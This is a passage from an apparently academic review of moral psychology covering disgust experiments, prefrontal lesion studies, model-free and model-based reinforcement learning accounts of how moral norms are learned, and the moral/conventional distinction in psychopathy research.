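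These criticisms weaken the division between a fast system and a slow one more than the idea that feeling matters in the footbridge case. We still need to explain why people treat the two cases differently when the number of deaths is the same. Cushman later proposed that people attach value to types of action as well as to expected outcomes, which would give them a reason to dislike pushing a person but not pulling a lever.

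### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Researchers can test whether feelings cause verdicts by giving people a feeling unrelated to the case. Psychologists call this an incidental emotion, and they call the emotion aroused by the act itself an integral one. The friend's anger about the leak is integral. If she is also sitting in a room that smells of rotten food, her disgust at the smell is incidental, and it should affect her opinion of the man only if feelings influence verdicts by themselves.

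Disgust suits this purpose because people can feel it without making a moral judgment, as they do towards insects and decaying food. Anger usually involves the thought that somebody has done something wrong, so an experimenter who made people angry might also make them judgmental.

Landy and Goodwin distinguish three easily confused claims about disgust. The weakest is that wrongdoing elicits disgust, which could be only a by-product of the moral judgment. A stronger claim is that disgust amplifies condemnation, so that people judge a wrong act more harshly when they feel disgusted. The strongest is that disgust moralises, making people condemn an act they would otherwise consider harmless.

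Early experiments seemed to support amplification. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often", and these people judged misdeeds more harshly when the story contained that word. Simone Schnall and colleagues got similar results with fart spray. In their other experiments, people who sat at a filthy desk or watched a revolting toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting* also judged more harshly, but only if they tended to pay attention to their bodies.

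Landy and Goodwin then pooled every experiment they could find, 31 published and 19 unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread. Across all 50 studies, disgust made verdicts slightly harsher (*d* = 0.11). Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that positive results were easier to publish. Landy and Goodwin therefore corrected the average for published studies by filling in results for an estimated ten missing studies. The effect fell to −0.01, which is practically zero.

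Even by the uncorrected figure, disgust accounts for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's verdicts. Landy and Goodwin regard this figure as an upper limit because many of the experiments gave people something to disapprove of as well as something disgusting. Participants at the filthy desk might have been annoyed with the experimenter for putting them there, and the toilet scene shows a drug addict retrieving his drugs. That disapproval could have carried over to the next verdict even if disgust had no effect.

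The effect was strongest in studies that used tastes and smells. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, and reported that the bitter drink made moral judgments much harsher (*d* = 1.09 compared with water). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. Participants drank Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), fruit punch or water, and rated six stories, including one about a shoplifter and one about a man who eats his dead dog.

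The bitter drink disgusted participants, with an average disgust rating of 5.84 out of 7. But on a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings of moral wrongness averaged 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the sweet drink. One of the statistical analyses found a reliable difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust is unlikely to explain it, because people were at least as harsh after the sweet drink. The result is less certain for political conservatives, who were especially sensitive to the bitter drink in the original experiment. Only 142 of them took part in the relevant comparisons, too few to rule out a modest effect.

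Evidence for moralisation was weaker to begin with. Landy and Goodwin found only 13 relevant studies, with a small average effect of 0.21, and the unpublished ones showed no reliable effect. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, from the University of Turku in Finland, describes two experiments that tested the claim. The first used morally neutral stories and had 87 participants. The second had 510 and compared neutral stories with stories about wrongdoing. Disgust made neither kind of act seem worse, and the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that disgust has no effect over the conclusion that the experiments had missed one.

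Some of the other failures to find an effect are weaker evidence. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, asked 498 people in Japan to write about either a disgusting experience or an ordinary day at home. The two groups' moral judgments didn't differ, but neither did the disgust they reported at the end of the survey, so the study hardly tested how disgust affects moral judgment.

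The research leaves little reason to think that disgust unrelated to the act being judged has much influence on moral judgment, and it removes what Landy and Goodwin call arguably the best evidence that feelings cause such judgments. This is a difficulty for Haidt, but if anything it supports Saariluoma's model. In that model, feelings come from a person's understanding of a situation, so a bad smell shouldn't change what anyone thinks of telling secrets.

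### Judgments after prefrontal damage

Neurologists have also studied the question in people who feel less emotion than usual. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that helps process emotion, can blunt people's feelings. If Greene is right, patients with this damage should be more willing to push the man off the bridge.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues found this in six patients, who approved of sacrificing one person to save several in cases like the footbridge more often than matched controls did. At least two other teams have found the same tendency. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients typically answer other moral questions normally, including whether it is all right to defraud the tax system. Their answers differ when the case involves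 seriously injuring someone with one's own hands.

Skin measurements link moral judgment to emotion more directly. Emotionally aroused people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma were less inclined to approve of the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before they approved of it. The review concludes from this and similar evidence that emotions appear to cause at least some moral judgments.

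People without brain damage differ in a similar way. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* links utilitarian answers to low concern for others, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* extends the link to people who have trouble identifying their own feelings. Neither result depends on a handful of patients, but people who care less about others may also differ in what they believe about the case or how seriously they take it.

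One objection to the patient studies is that six people is a very small group. Another is that brain injuries rarely match the areas a theory distinguishes. Quinlan and Cohen recount a dispute over whether the damage included an area to which Greene had assigned utilitarian reasoning. If it did, the patients should have given fewer utilitarian answers. Greene replied that the patients had no emotional reaction to overcome, and that the area they needed for utilitarian reasoning was intact. His critics thought he lacked evidence for this.

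The damage also seems to affect understanding, which is a more serious problem. Patients tend to ignore intentions and judge an act mostly by its outcome, so they would probably be too lenient about the man's failed attempt to do harm and too harsh about the harm he caused by mistake. It is hard to say how much of this failure to consider what someone else was thinking comes from missing emotion. If patients both understand cases differently and feel less about them, their answers can't show how feeling affects judgment when understanding stays the same.

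It isn't clear that the patients always feel less. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, as if they were especially angry. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotion doesn't account for both this result and the patients' judgments about pushing someone off a bridge. But the game involved real money and the bridge dilemma was hypothetical, so the two tasks may not measure the same thing.

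Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that the region helps people regulate their emotions. Greene himself later proposed that it combines emotional responses with other considerations into an overall judgment. Either idea might explain why the same patients seem cold in one experiment and hot-headed in another. Both also make the lesion studies weaker evidence that feeling alone stops people from pushing the man.

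In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The patients approved of utilitarian options less often than controls and showed stronger skin responses. Greater arousal again went with refusing to harm, which fits Greene's theory. But the damage was to a memory system rather than a supposed centre of emotion, so what a person can remember or imagine about a case may affect how strongly they feel about it.

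### Whether the feeling has to be about the act

Defenders of emotion can fairly reply to the disgust experiments that there is no obvious reason why a feeling about a drink should have the same influence as a feeling about a betrayal. A person who drinks something bitter knows, or can easily find out, that the nasty feeling comes from the drink, while the friend's anger is about the man and what he did. Landy and Goodwin accept that their results leave room for such a difference, and mention anger, which was not measured, as one feeling that might still drive verdicts.

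Integral emotion is much harder to test. An experimenter can change a drink without changing the story, but to make people angrier about the leak, she would have to make it more malicious or harmful, which would also give them better reasons to condemn it. The skin measurements partly avoid this problem because the story stays the same and only people's reactions vary. But a correlation can't show whether strong reactions lead people to reject an act or result from rejecting it.

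Integral feelings don't always predict verdicts well, either. Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which option would do the least harm predicted their choices better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy did. In a related study, people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin more by whether they thought the spitting affected anyone badly than by how disgusting they found it.

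People need to understand an act to judge it, and changing what they know about someone's intention can move their verdict by half the rating scale. They may not need to feel much at the moment of judging, since patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex answer most moral questions normally. But people might still care about harm only because they have feelings about it, so this doesn't show that feeling is irrelevant.

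But those patients had usually learned their norms before they were injured, and Saariluoma is concerned with how people acquire norms. An adult who feels little about a broken confidence can still remember the rule against breaking one. Someone who never felt bad about hurting a friend might have no reason to adopt the rule. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this part of the brain before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, and that attempts to correct it fail repeatedly. This is roughly what one would expect if feeling matters more for learning norms than for applying them. But people with early damage are also insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, so they may have trouble learning from any bad result, whether or not it hurts someone else.

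## How actions come to feel right or wrong through learning

Saariluoma does not explain how a bad feeling about a result becomes attached to the act that caused it. The man who told a colleague about his friend's job loss enjoyed telling the story and felt guilty only later, when his friend stopped answering his messages. Reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards and punishments, offers one explanation. Engineers also use it to train programs, including language models.

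### Prediction errors

In the simplest version, a learner keeps a number, Q, for each action. Q stands for how good or bad the results of that action have tended to be. After acting, the learner compares the outcome, r, with Q and moves Q part of the way towards it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value of Q. The difference in brackets, r − Q, is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the learner expected. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the value. At 0 the learner learns nothing, and at 1 only the latest outcome counts.

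Suppose the man starts with no feelings about passing on secrets, so Q is 0, and his learning rate is 0.3. He passes on a secret three times. Each time it hurts a friend and he feels bad, which counts as −1.

| Disclosure | Q before | Outcome | Prediction error | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Second | −0.30 | −1 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Third | −0.51 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.657 |

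The outcome is always equally bad, but the man learns less each time because he expects it more. If he carried on, Q would approach −1, and he would eventually learn nothing new from hurting a friend.

He doesn't need to remember the episodes either. The third episode accounts for 0.30 of the final value, the second for 0.21 and the first for about 0.15, but Q contains only the total. So he might feel uneasy about passing on a secret without being able to say why. Saariluoma's primary ethical schema contains more than Q because it keeps the situation as well as the action and the feeling.

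A friend may take a week to find out that a secret has been shared, and by then the man has done hundreds of other things. Temporal difference learning, an extension of the formula, handles such delays by passing values backwards along a chain of events. Once the man has learned that trouble follows when a talkative colleague knows a secret, he can register a loss as soon as the colleague knows, before the friend hears. That loss lowers the value of telling the colleague.

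The formula doesn't explain why a friend's pain should count as −1. For someone who enjoyed humiliating her, the same event might count as +1, and he would learn to pass on more secrets. Because r depends on what a person cares about, the theory still needs appraisal, or something like it, to set its value.

### When telling would hurt nobody

Now suppose the friend has found a better job and tells everyone at a party how she lost the old one. The next day, someone who missed the party asks the man about it. Telling the story would hurt nobody, but his value for passing on what she told him is still −0.657, and he hesitates. This is model-free learning, which stores a value for an action based on its past results, without predicting what the action will do this time. If he tells the story anyway and nothing happens, so that r is 0, the value rises only to about −0.46. It would take six harmless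 disclosures to bring it above −0.1, and he won't make that many if he avoids the subject.

In model-based learning, a person learns what actions lead to, and predicts an action's results when deciding whether to take it. The man might think that an ordinary secret has an 80 per cent chance of getting back to his friend and hurting her. The value of telling it is then 0.8 × −1, or −0.8. After the party, the chance of hurting her is zero, so the value is zero. He can work this out immediately, without first telling anyone anything.

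Forecasting takes more effort, because each choice leads to further choices and the possibilities multiply. Its accuracy also depends on how well the person understands the situation. The man presumably told his colleague because he didn't expect the news to spread, and a vague dislike of passing on secrets would have served his friend better than his forecast did.

Model-free learning can guide behaviour when model-based learning cannot. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Rats with brain damage that prevented model-based learning from guiding their behaviour kept pressing after they had eaten their fill, as though pressing the lever had become worthwhile in itself.

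### Values for actions and values for outcomes

In 2013, Cushman used this distinction to revise Greene's contrast between emotion and reasoning. Calculating that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to act. People who would sacrifice one person to save five must also care about the five, so their supposedly unemotional judgment involves feeling. The supposedly emotional judgment against pushing a man off a bridge also involves thought, because someone must recognise the act as pushing, or as harming him on purpose, before recoiling from it.

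Cushman concluded that both systems combine cognition and feeling but assign value to different things. Through model-free learning, people come to value or dislike actions, such as pushing someone or breaking a promise. In model-based learning, they value or dislike outcomes, such as a death or a lost friendship, and choose the action they expect to turn out best. According to Ayars, Cushman thinks people are reluctant to push someone because they have learned from playgrounds and films that pushing usually leads to distress and punishment. They have no such experience with diverting trains.

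Cushman allows that people can attach model-free values to actions described more abstractly, such as "harm a person", as well as to particular movements of the body. Otherwise the theory couldn't cover betraying a confidence, which people can do by talking, writing or raising an eyebrow. The theory also requires that people learn from what happens to others, because most people condemn acts they have never tried. Ayars considers the evidence for model-free learning by observation tentative.

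Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, made a very similar proposal. Like Cushman, she thinks people can also acquire model-free values through instruction and imagination. Parents warn their children not to hit, and children can imagine what would happen if they did, so they may come to dislike hitting even if they have rarely hit anyone. This would also help Saariluoma explain why the doctors gave up smoking without having had lung cancer.

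Crockett added a third system, which she calls Pavlovian. It produces fixed, reflex-like responses, so that people approach signs of something good and hold back from signs of something bad. People can learn to see new things as threats, but their response to a threat doesn't change. She describes the three systems as voting on what to do. Suppose the man is deciding whether to tell his friend's brother about her debt, since the brother could lend her money. His forecast favours telling, his history with secrets counts against it, and the thought of her face when she finds out makes him hold back.

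Crockett also uses the Pavlovian system to explain why people judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. She suggests that when people think through the results of an action, they tend to stop at the first unpleasant one. Suppose the brother will lend the money only after confronting his sister and reducing her to tears. The man stops at the tears and never considers the loan, so telling looks bad. Now suppose the brother would lend the money straight away and the tears are only a by-product. His sister still cries and gets the money, but the man can ignore her tears and consider the loan.

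Some findings from drug and stress research fit this account. Crockett links the Pavlovian system to serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and reports that enhancing serotonin function makes people less willing to harm one person to save several. Stress has the same effect, and it also shifts people from model-based towards model-free choice. But anything that makes people more cautious might lead them to give the same answers, so these findings are fairly weak evidence for three separate systems.

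### Firing a fake gun

If people attach value to actions themselves, a violent act should feel bad even when everyone knows it is harmless. Cushman and colleagues tested this in 2012 by asking people to fire a fake gun at an experimenter, draw a blunt knife across someone's throat and smack a baby doll against a table. The participants' blood vessels narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion. Performing the acts was also more aversive than watching them. Imagining the experimenter dead should upset an onlooker about as much as the person holding the gun, so at least part of the reaction seems to come from performing the act.

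The experiment demonstrates the aversion but not how people acquired it. Hardly any of the participants can have learned it by shooting somebody and regretting it. If they learned it from the consequences of shooting, they must have done so through films, warnings or imagination, and the experimenters didn't observe any of that learning.

Being averse to doing something is different from judging other people for doing it. In 2014, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman looked for a link between the two by asking people how they would feel about experiences such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break a leg. Aversion to acts like the fake stabbing predicted who would reject harmful trade-offs in moral dilemmas, but aversion to outcomes like the broken leg did not. Ayars points out that a strong belief in rules against harm could explain both the discomfort with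 the stage knife and the moral judgments.

### Electric shocks for a stranger

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues scanned people's brains as they learned which choices led to electric shocks. Each participant first chose between two abstract pictures. Each picture usually led to its own coloured zone, but about 30 per cent of the time it led to the other one. There, the participant chose between two more pictures and found out whether the result was a shock. The chances of a shock changed gradually throughout, so there was always something new to learn.

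Participants made decisions about shocks for themselves in half of the 272 trials, and about shocks for a stranger in the other half. The stranger had waved a gloved hand at them from the other side of a door. Nobody received a shock during the scan, but the experimenters had told participants that they and the stranger would get 10 per cent of their shocks afterwards.

The two kinds of learning should lead to different choices after an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses picture A, which usually leads to the blue zone, but this time ends up in the yellow zone and causes a shock. A model-free learner associates the shock with A, so they should switch to B. A model-based learner associates it with the yellow zone, which B usually leads to, so they should stay with A.

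Of the 41 participants, 36 were suitable for the analysis, and they made 9,792 choices in total. They used both kinds of learning for themselves and for the stranger, but model-free learning had more influence when the stranger's shocks were at stake. Participants were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, whichever zone they had landed in. When a choice had led to no shock, it made no detectable difference whether the stranger or the participant had been spared.

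Lockwood and colleagues then compared several mathematical models of the choices. The best one included separate learning rates for painful and painless outcomes, and a weight between 0 and 1 for how much people relied on model-based learning. The model did better when this weight could differ between recipients, averaging 0.55 for oneself and 0.45 for the stranger. It did not improve further when people's general tendency to repeat a choice could also differ between recipients.

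The difference is modest, and it may be because people put less effort into protecting a stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think this unlikely but don't rule it out. Participants took as long to choose for the stranger as for themselves, and they rated the two sets of shocks as equally unpleasant.

The links with moral judgment are mixed. Participants who most strongly rejected harming one person to help several tended to be the most model-free when learning on the stranger's behalf, as Cushman and Crockett would expect. But the correlation was 0.37, which is only weak evidence in such a small group. Cushman's theory also suggests that model-free learners judge violent acts by how unpleasant they would be to perform. Instead, several signs of model-free learning were associated with judging acts by how much suffering they cause. Lockwood and colleagues reply that model-free learning is itself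 sensitive to recent outcomes. That is true, but it makes the contrast between valuing actions and valuing outcomes less clear than Cushman's theory implies.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

Avoiding a picture that leads to shocks is very different from deciding whether to keep a secret. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 people, using moral dilemmas adapted from historical events. One dilemma was whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals, and another was whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs the likely good and bad results, favoured the other. Participants made 13 choices and read the outcome of each before making the next.

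Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In one, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly. In the other, the outcomes were reversed. The rule sometimes called for action and sometimes for doing nothing, so nobody could succeed by always answering "yes". In an invented example, a participant who chose to tell a friend's sister about the friend's secret drinking would then read either that the friend got treatment or that the friend cut off contact with both the participant and the sister.

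Experiment 1 had 387 participants in two groups. In the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last. In the group where rule-following succeeded, that share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent. The experimenters never told participants which strategy worked, and most of those who said they used the outcomes seemed unaware of the pattern.

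Before choosing, participants also rated how morally right an action was. These ratings shifted in the same direction as their choices, but the change was statistically reliable only where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded. In Experiment 2 it wasn't reliable in either group, although an analysis across the experiments found an overall effect. Outcomes therefore changed people's choices more clearly than their moral ratings. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants interpreted the question about rightness as asking about the act itself, regardless of its results.

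#### Learning about acts and about strategies

Someone who reads that telling the sister ended a friendship could conclude that telling her was a mistake. They could also conclude, more broadly, that it is a mistake to override rules whenever the benefits look greater. Maier and colleagues call learning about acts behavioural, and learning about ways of deciding metacognitive. Only metacognitive learning should carry over to a dilemma about stolen records.

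They built a model-free and a model-based version of each. The model-free version of metacognitive learning uses the formula from the secret example, except that Q is the value of a strategy and r is how right the person thinks the decision was. The model-based version estimates how often each strategy leads to a good outcome. For instance, a learner might start with one imagined success and one imagined failure for cost-benefit reasoning, which gives an estimate of one half. Three good outcomes in a row would raise it to four fifths. The behavioural models use the same calculations, but learn only whether it is better to act or to do nothing. Two more models assume no learning.

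The table shows what share of participants each type of model described best, as a range across Experiments 2 to 4.

| What people learned about | Where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded | Where rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 85.5–92.5% | 27.9–41.9% |
| Acts | 5.0–11.1% | 53.5–67.3% |
| Nothing | 2.5–5.4% | 3.4–4.8% |

Maier and colleagues think the two worlds differ so much because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while there are many rules. Someone who learns that telling the truth was wise in one dilemma has learned little about whether to obey the law in the next. If this explanation is right, people should learn to keep confidences more easily than they learn to respect rules in general. Testing this would require an experiment in which the same rule comes up repeatedly. The existing behavioural models can't settle the question because they treat quitting a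 job and buying stolen records as the same kind of act.

Most of the strategy learners fitted the model-based version. In Experiment 2, participants who had seen rules succeed also expected that following a rule would turn out better in new dilemmas. But the two groups felt much the same about harmless versions of violent acts, such as firing a prop gun, so this test showed no sign of model-free learning. Thirteen stories are probably too few to change an aversion that goes back to childhood, and Maier and colleagues say they hadn't optimised their experiments to separate the two kinds of learning.

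#### From the stories to other decisions

To see whether the lessons carried over, Maier and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about sacrificing some people for the sake of others. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed were more willing to accept such sacrifices, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.56 in Experiment 1 and 0.42 in Experiment 2).

Participants in Experiment 2 also divided £200 between two charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supported conventional medical research. People who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave an average of £97.70 to the charity promoting infection trials, compared with £86.73 in the other group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In Experiment 3, 834 people made three such decisions. The two groups did not differ reliably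 overall, but they did among participants who had learned about strategies.

Experiment 4 addressed the concern that participants were giving the answers the experimenters seemed to want. The 727 participants did the dilemmas in one online study and answered the later questions in another, which seemed to come from different researchers at another institution. The two studies were about two hours apart on average. Strategy learners' attitudes and donations still differed depending on which world they had been in.

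These results for strategy learners call for some caution because the researchers identified them from their choices during the dilemmas, and there were far more of them in one world than in the other. The strategy learners in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the outcomes they saw. The questionnaire results in the first three experiments avoid this problem because they compare everyone randomly assigned to one world with everyone assigned to the other.

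Because few participants failed to learn, Maier and colleagues infer that at most 5 per cent of people would stick to moral rules however bad the results. This seems too strong a conclusion, because the victims were fictional and the same strategy worked every time, whereas a real friend sometimes forgives a betrayal or never hears about it. Two hours is also too short to show whether a moral conviction lasts.

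The participants also came to the experiment already believing that suffering is bad, and learned which way of deciding would lead to outcomes they already preferred. Those who reacted emotionally to the outcomes showed more evidence of learning about strategies, which fits the idea that feelings are what make outcomes seem good or bad. But those who took the task seriously and found the outcomes plausible also showed more evidence of learning, so the emotion may only have been a sign that they were paying attention.

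### One dilemma, 125 times

*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a team that included Cushman and all three researchers from the 13-dilemma experiments, aims to separate the two kinds of learning. It illustrates the difference with a friend who asks you about her outfit. You tell her honestly that it is out of style, just as she gets an unpleasant text message, and she looks upset. Model-free learning would make you less honest next time, while model-based learning would let you attribute her mood to the text.

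Their experiment used a moral choice as the first stage of the two-stage design. Participants imagined that they were directing a runaway railway wagon full of dangerous germs and explosives. One track led to a reservoir, where the wagon might give about 100 people a disease that kills 2 per cent of those infected. The other track, which staff had orders not to use, led to a colleague whom the wagon might kill. Choosing the reservoir followed the rules, but cost-benefit reasoning favoured the track with the colleague. In 30 per cent of trials, a computer error sent the wagon down the track the participant had not chosen. Either track could turn out well or badly.

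Suppose all values start at 0 and the learning rate is again 0.3. Someone sends the wagon towards the colleague, but it goes to the reservoir by mistake and contaminates the water, which counts as −1. Model-free learning lowers the value of the choice to −0.30, so a purely model-free learner would tend to switch. Model-based learning instead lowers the value of reaching the reservoir to −0.30. Choosing the colleague's track leads there only 30 per cent of the time, so its forecast value is 0.3 × −0.30, or −0.09, compared with 0.7 × −0.30, or −0.21, for choosing the reservoir. A purely model-based learner would therefore tend to make the same choice again.

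The 130 people in the analysis each made 125 choices and showed signs of both kinds of learning. When the computer had worked properly, they repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent, as if the two kinds of learning had cancelled each other out. Model-based learning had an average weight of 45 per cent in the fitted model.

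Tahmasebi and colleagues found the model-free learning that hadn't appeared with the prop gun. But the effects are small, since people repeated their previous choice almost nine times out of ten whatever had happened. The dilemma also never changed, so participants may have learned only which track to choose, or even which key to press, and nothing about rules.

### Ayars's objections and the newer experiments

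Ayars raised her objections to Cushman's theory before any of the experiments with shocks, stories or wagons. One is that there is little evidence about people's different histories of reward and punishment. If experience teaches people to dislike pushing, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Yet about 90 per cent of people condemn pushing the man off the bridge, and children do so from the age of three. Boys use more physical force than girls and watch more violence, but a study of 8,778 people found only a slight difference between men's and women's judgments. Cushman also predicted that people would mind typical ways of harming someone more than unusual ones, but they are just as opposed to pushing the man with a long pole as by hand.

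Maier and colleagues have answered part of this objection. Ayars could only compare groups that differ in many ways besides their experience of violence. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned the outcomes each person saw, and different outcomes led to different choices. But the participants' learning seems to have been mostly model-based, whereas Cushman's explanation of why people object to pushing depends on model-free values. The experiments also can't show whether frequent shoving or betrayed secrets in childhood would change a person's moral judgments as an adult.

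Intention is harder to fit into the theory. If the man reveals a secret to punish his friend, he intends her pain. If he does it to protect somebody else, knowing it will hurt her, her pain is a side effect. People generally judge intended harm more severely, but the friend suffers either way, so a value he learned from her suffering should be the same in both cases. Cushman might reply that intended harm brings more punishment. Ayars doubts the difference is large enough, because people rarely excuse harm that someone knowingly caused. For example, a child who reaches for a toy, knowing that everything else on the shelf will fall and break, still gets into trouble.

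None of the newer experiments compares intended harm with harm as a side effect, so they don't answer this objection. Crockett's idea that people stop thinking ahead at the first unpleasant result may avoid it, and Ayars accepts that her criticism applies less to Crockett. But that idea explains the difference between the two kinds of harm by how people think ahead, so it doesn't support the claim that people learned the difference from past results.

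Ayars's most basic objection is that people find many things aversive without thinking them wrong. She imagines Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. This bad surprise should sharply lower the value of going to cafés, and Sam might never enter one again. But if he did, he wouldn't feel guilty or disapprove of the people inside. Similarly, the participants who smacked a doll against a table presumably didn't believe they had done anything immoral.

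The experiment with electric shocks doesn't show whether people can turn a merely unpleasant experience into a moral objection, since someone can avoid a picture that leads to shocks without thinking it's immoral to choose it. Maier and colleagues came closer by asking for moral ratings, which shifted somewhat with the outcomes. But they presented every choice as a moral one, with a familiar rule on one side, so their participants never had to make that step by themselves.

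Ayars suggests that people condemn an act when they recognise that it breaks a rule, and that a learned aversion may be needed to give the rule force. After three betrayals, the man in the example has learned a value of −0.657 for passing on secrets, so he is reluctant to do it again. If Ayars is right, he won't think it wrong, or blame anyone else for doing it, until he also has a rule against it.

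## How reactions to single cases become general rules

The man in the example has a bad feeling about passing on secrets but does not yet have a rule against it. People also hold rules they have no feelings about. A pupil who knows her school forbids chewing gum may report a classmate for it without ever having felt bad about chewing gum herself. So a theory of norms has to explain more than how people come to dislike things.

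### Hitting a classmate and talking in class

The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana asked children about misbehaviour to study how they tell different kinds of rule apart. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) uses eight short stories of this type, and an interviewer asks four questions about each. In four of the stories, a child breaks a moral rule by hitting another child, knocking one over, smashing the school piano or taking someone's bag. In the other four, which are about conventions, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and another turns his back on the teacher.

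| Question | Typical answer about hitting | Typical answer about talking in class |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do it? | No | No |
| How bad is it, from 1 to 10? | Very bad | Less bad |
| Why is it bad? | It hurts him | We have a rule against it |
| Would it be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it? | No | Yes |

The question about the teacher is the most revealing because it separates rules that depend on somebody's authority from rules that don't. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, reports that children make this distinction from 39 months. Adults may help them learn it. Caregivers tend to talk about what happened to the victim when a child hits someone, but about the rule or the punishment when a child breaks a convention.

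Blair's claim that people make the distinction across cultures is more controversial. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar. Many thought it was a grave wrong, not just a breach of custom, for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. In 1993, a study by Haidt, Koller and Dias compared groups in Brazil and the United States and found that poorer people were more likely than richer ones to condemn harmless but offensive acts wherever they took place.

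Turiel's defenders can reply that people who think the chicken dinner hurts the dead father's soul are treating it as a harm. That reply doesn't explain a 2007 study in which Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked people about an officer who whips a sailor. People were much more willing to accept the whipping on a ship three hundred years ago, when it was common practice, than on a modern one. The sailor's pain is the same in both cases, so even judgments about serious harm can depend on what a society permits.

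### Offenders who condemned everything

Blair suspected that the distinction depends on emotion, and looked for evidence in people with psychopathy. This developmental disorder combines reduced guilt, empathy and attachment with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. People who have it react less than others to signs of distress. If children learn how hitting differs from talking in class by noticing that hitting upsets the victim, people with psychopathy should have trouble making the distinction.

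In 1995, Blair reported that psychopathic offenders treated breaches of convention much like moral offences, and mentioned the victim's welfare less often than other people did when explaining why an act was bad. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the offenders in this small sample tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed them. One would expect someone who is indifferent to victims to make the opposite mistake, and say that hitting is fine if the teacher permits it, but the offenders may just have wanted to look reformed.

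Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to rule out this possibility in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, in which condemning everything would no longer make a good impression. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but some components of psychopathy were related to performance, as was IQ.

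Dolan and Fullam partly reproduced Blair's result in 115 boys aged 13 to 18 who had serious conduct problems and lived in secure care or young offenders' institutions in England. Under the normal rules, boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of act as well as the others did, although they considered both kinds more acceptable than boys with low scores did. When the teacher gave permission, they distinguished the two kinds less than boys with medium scores did.

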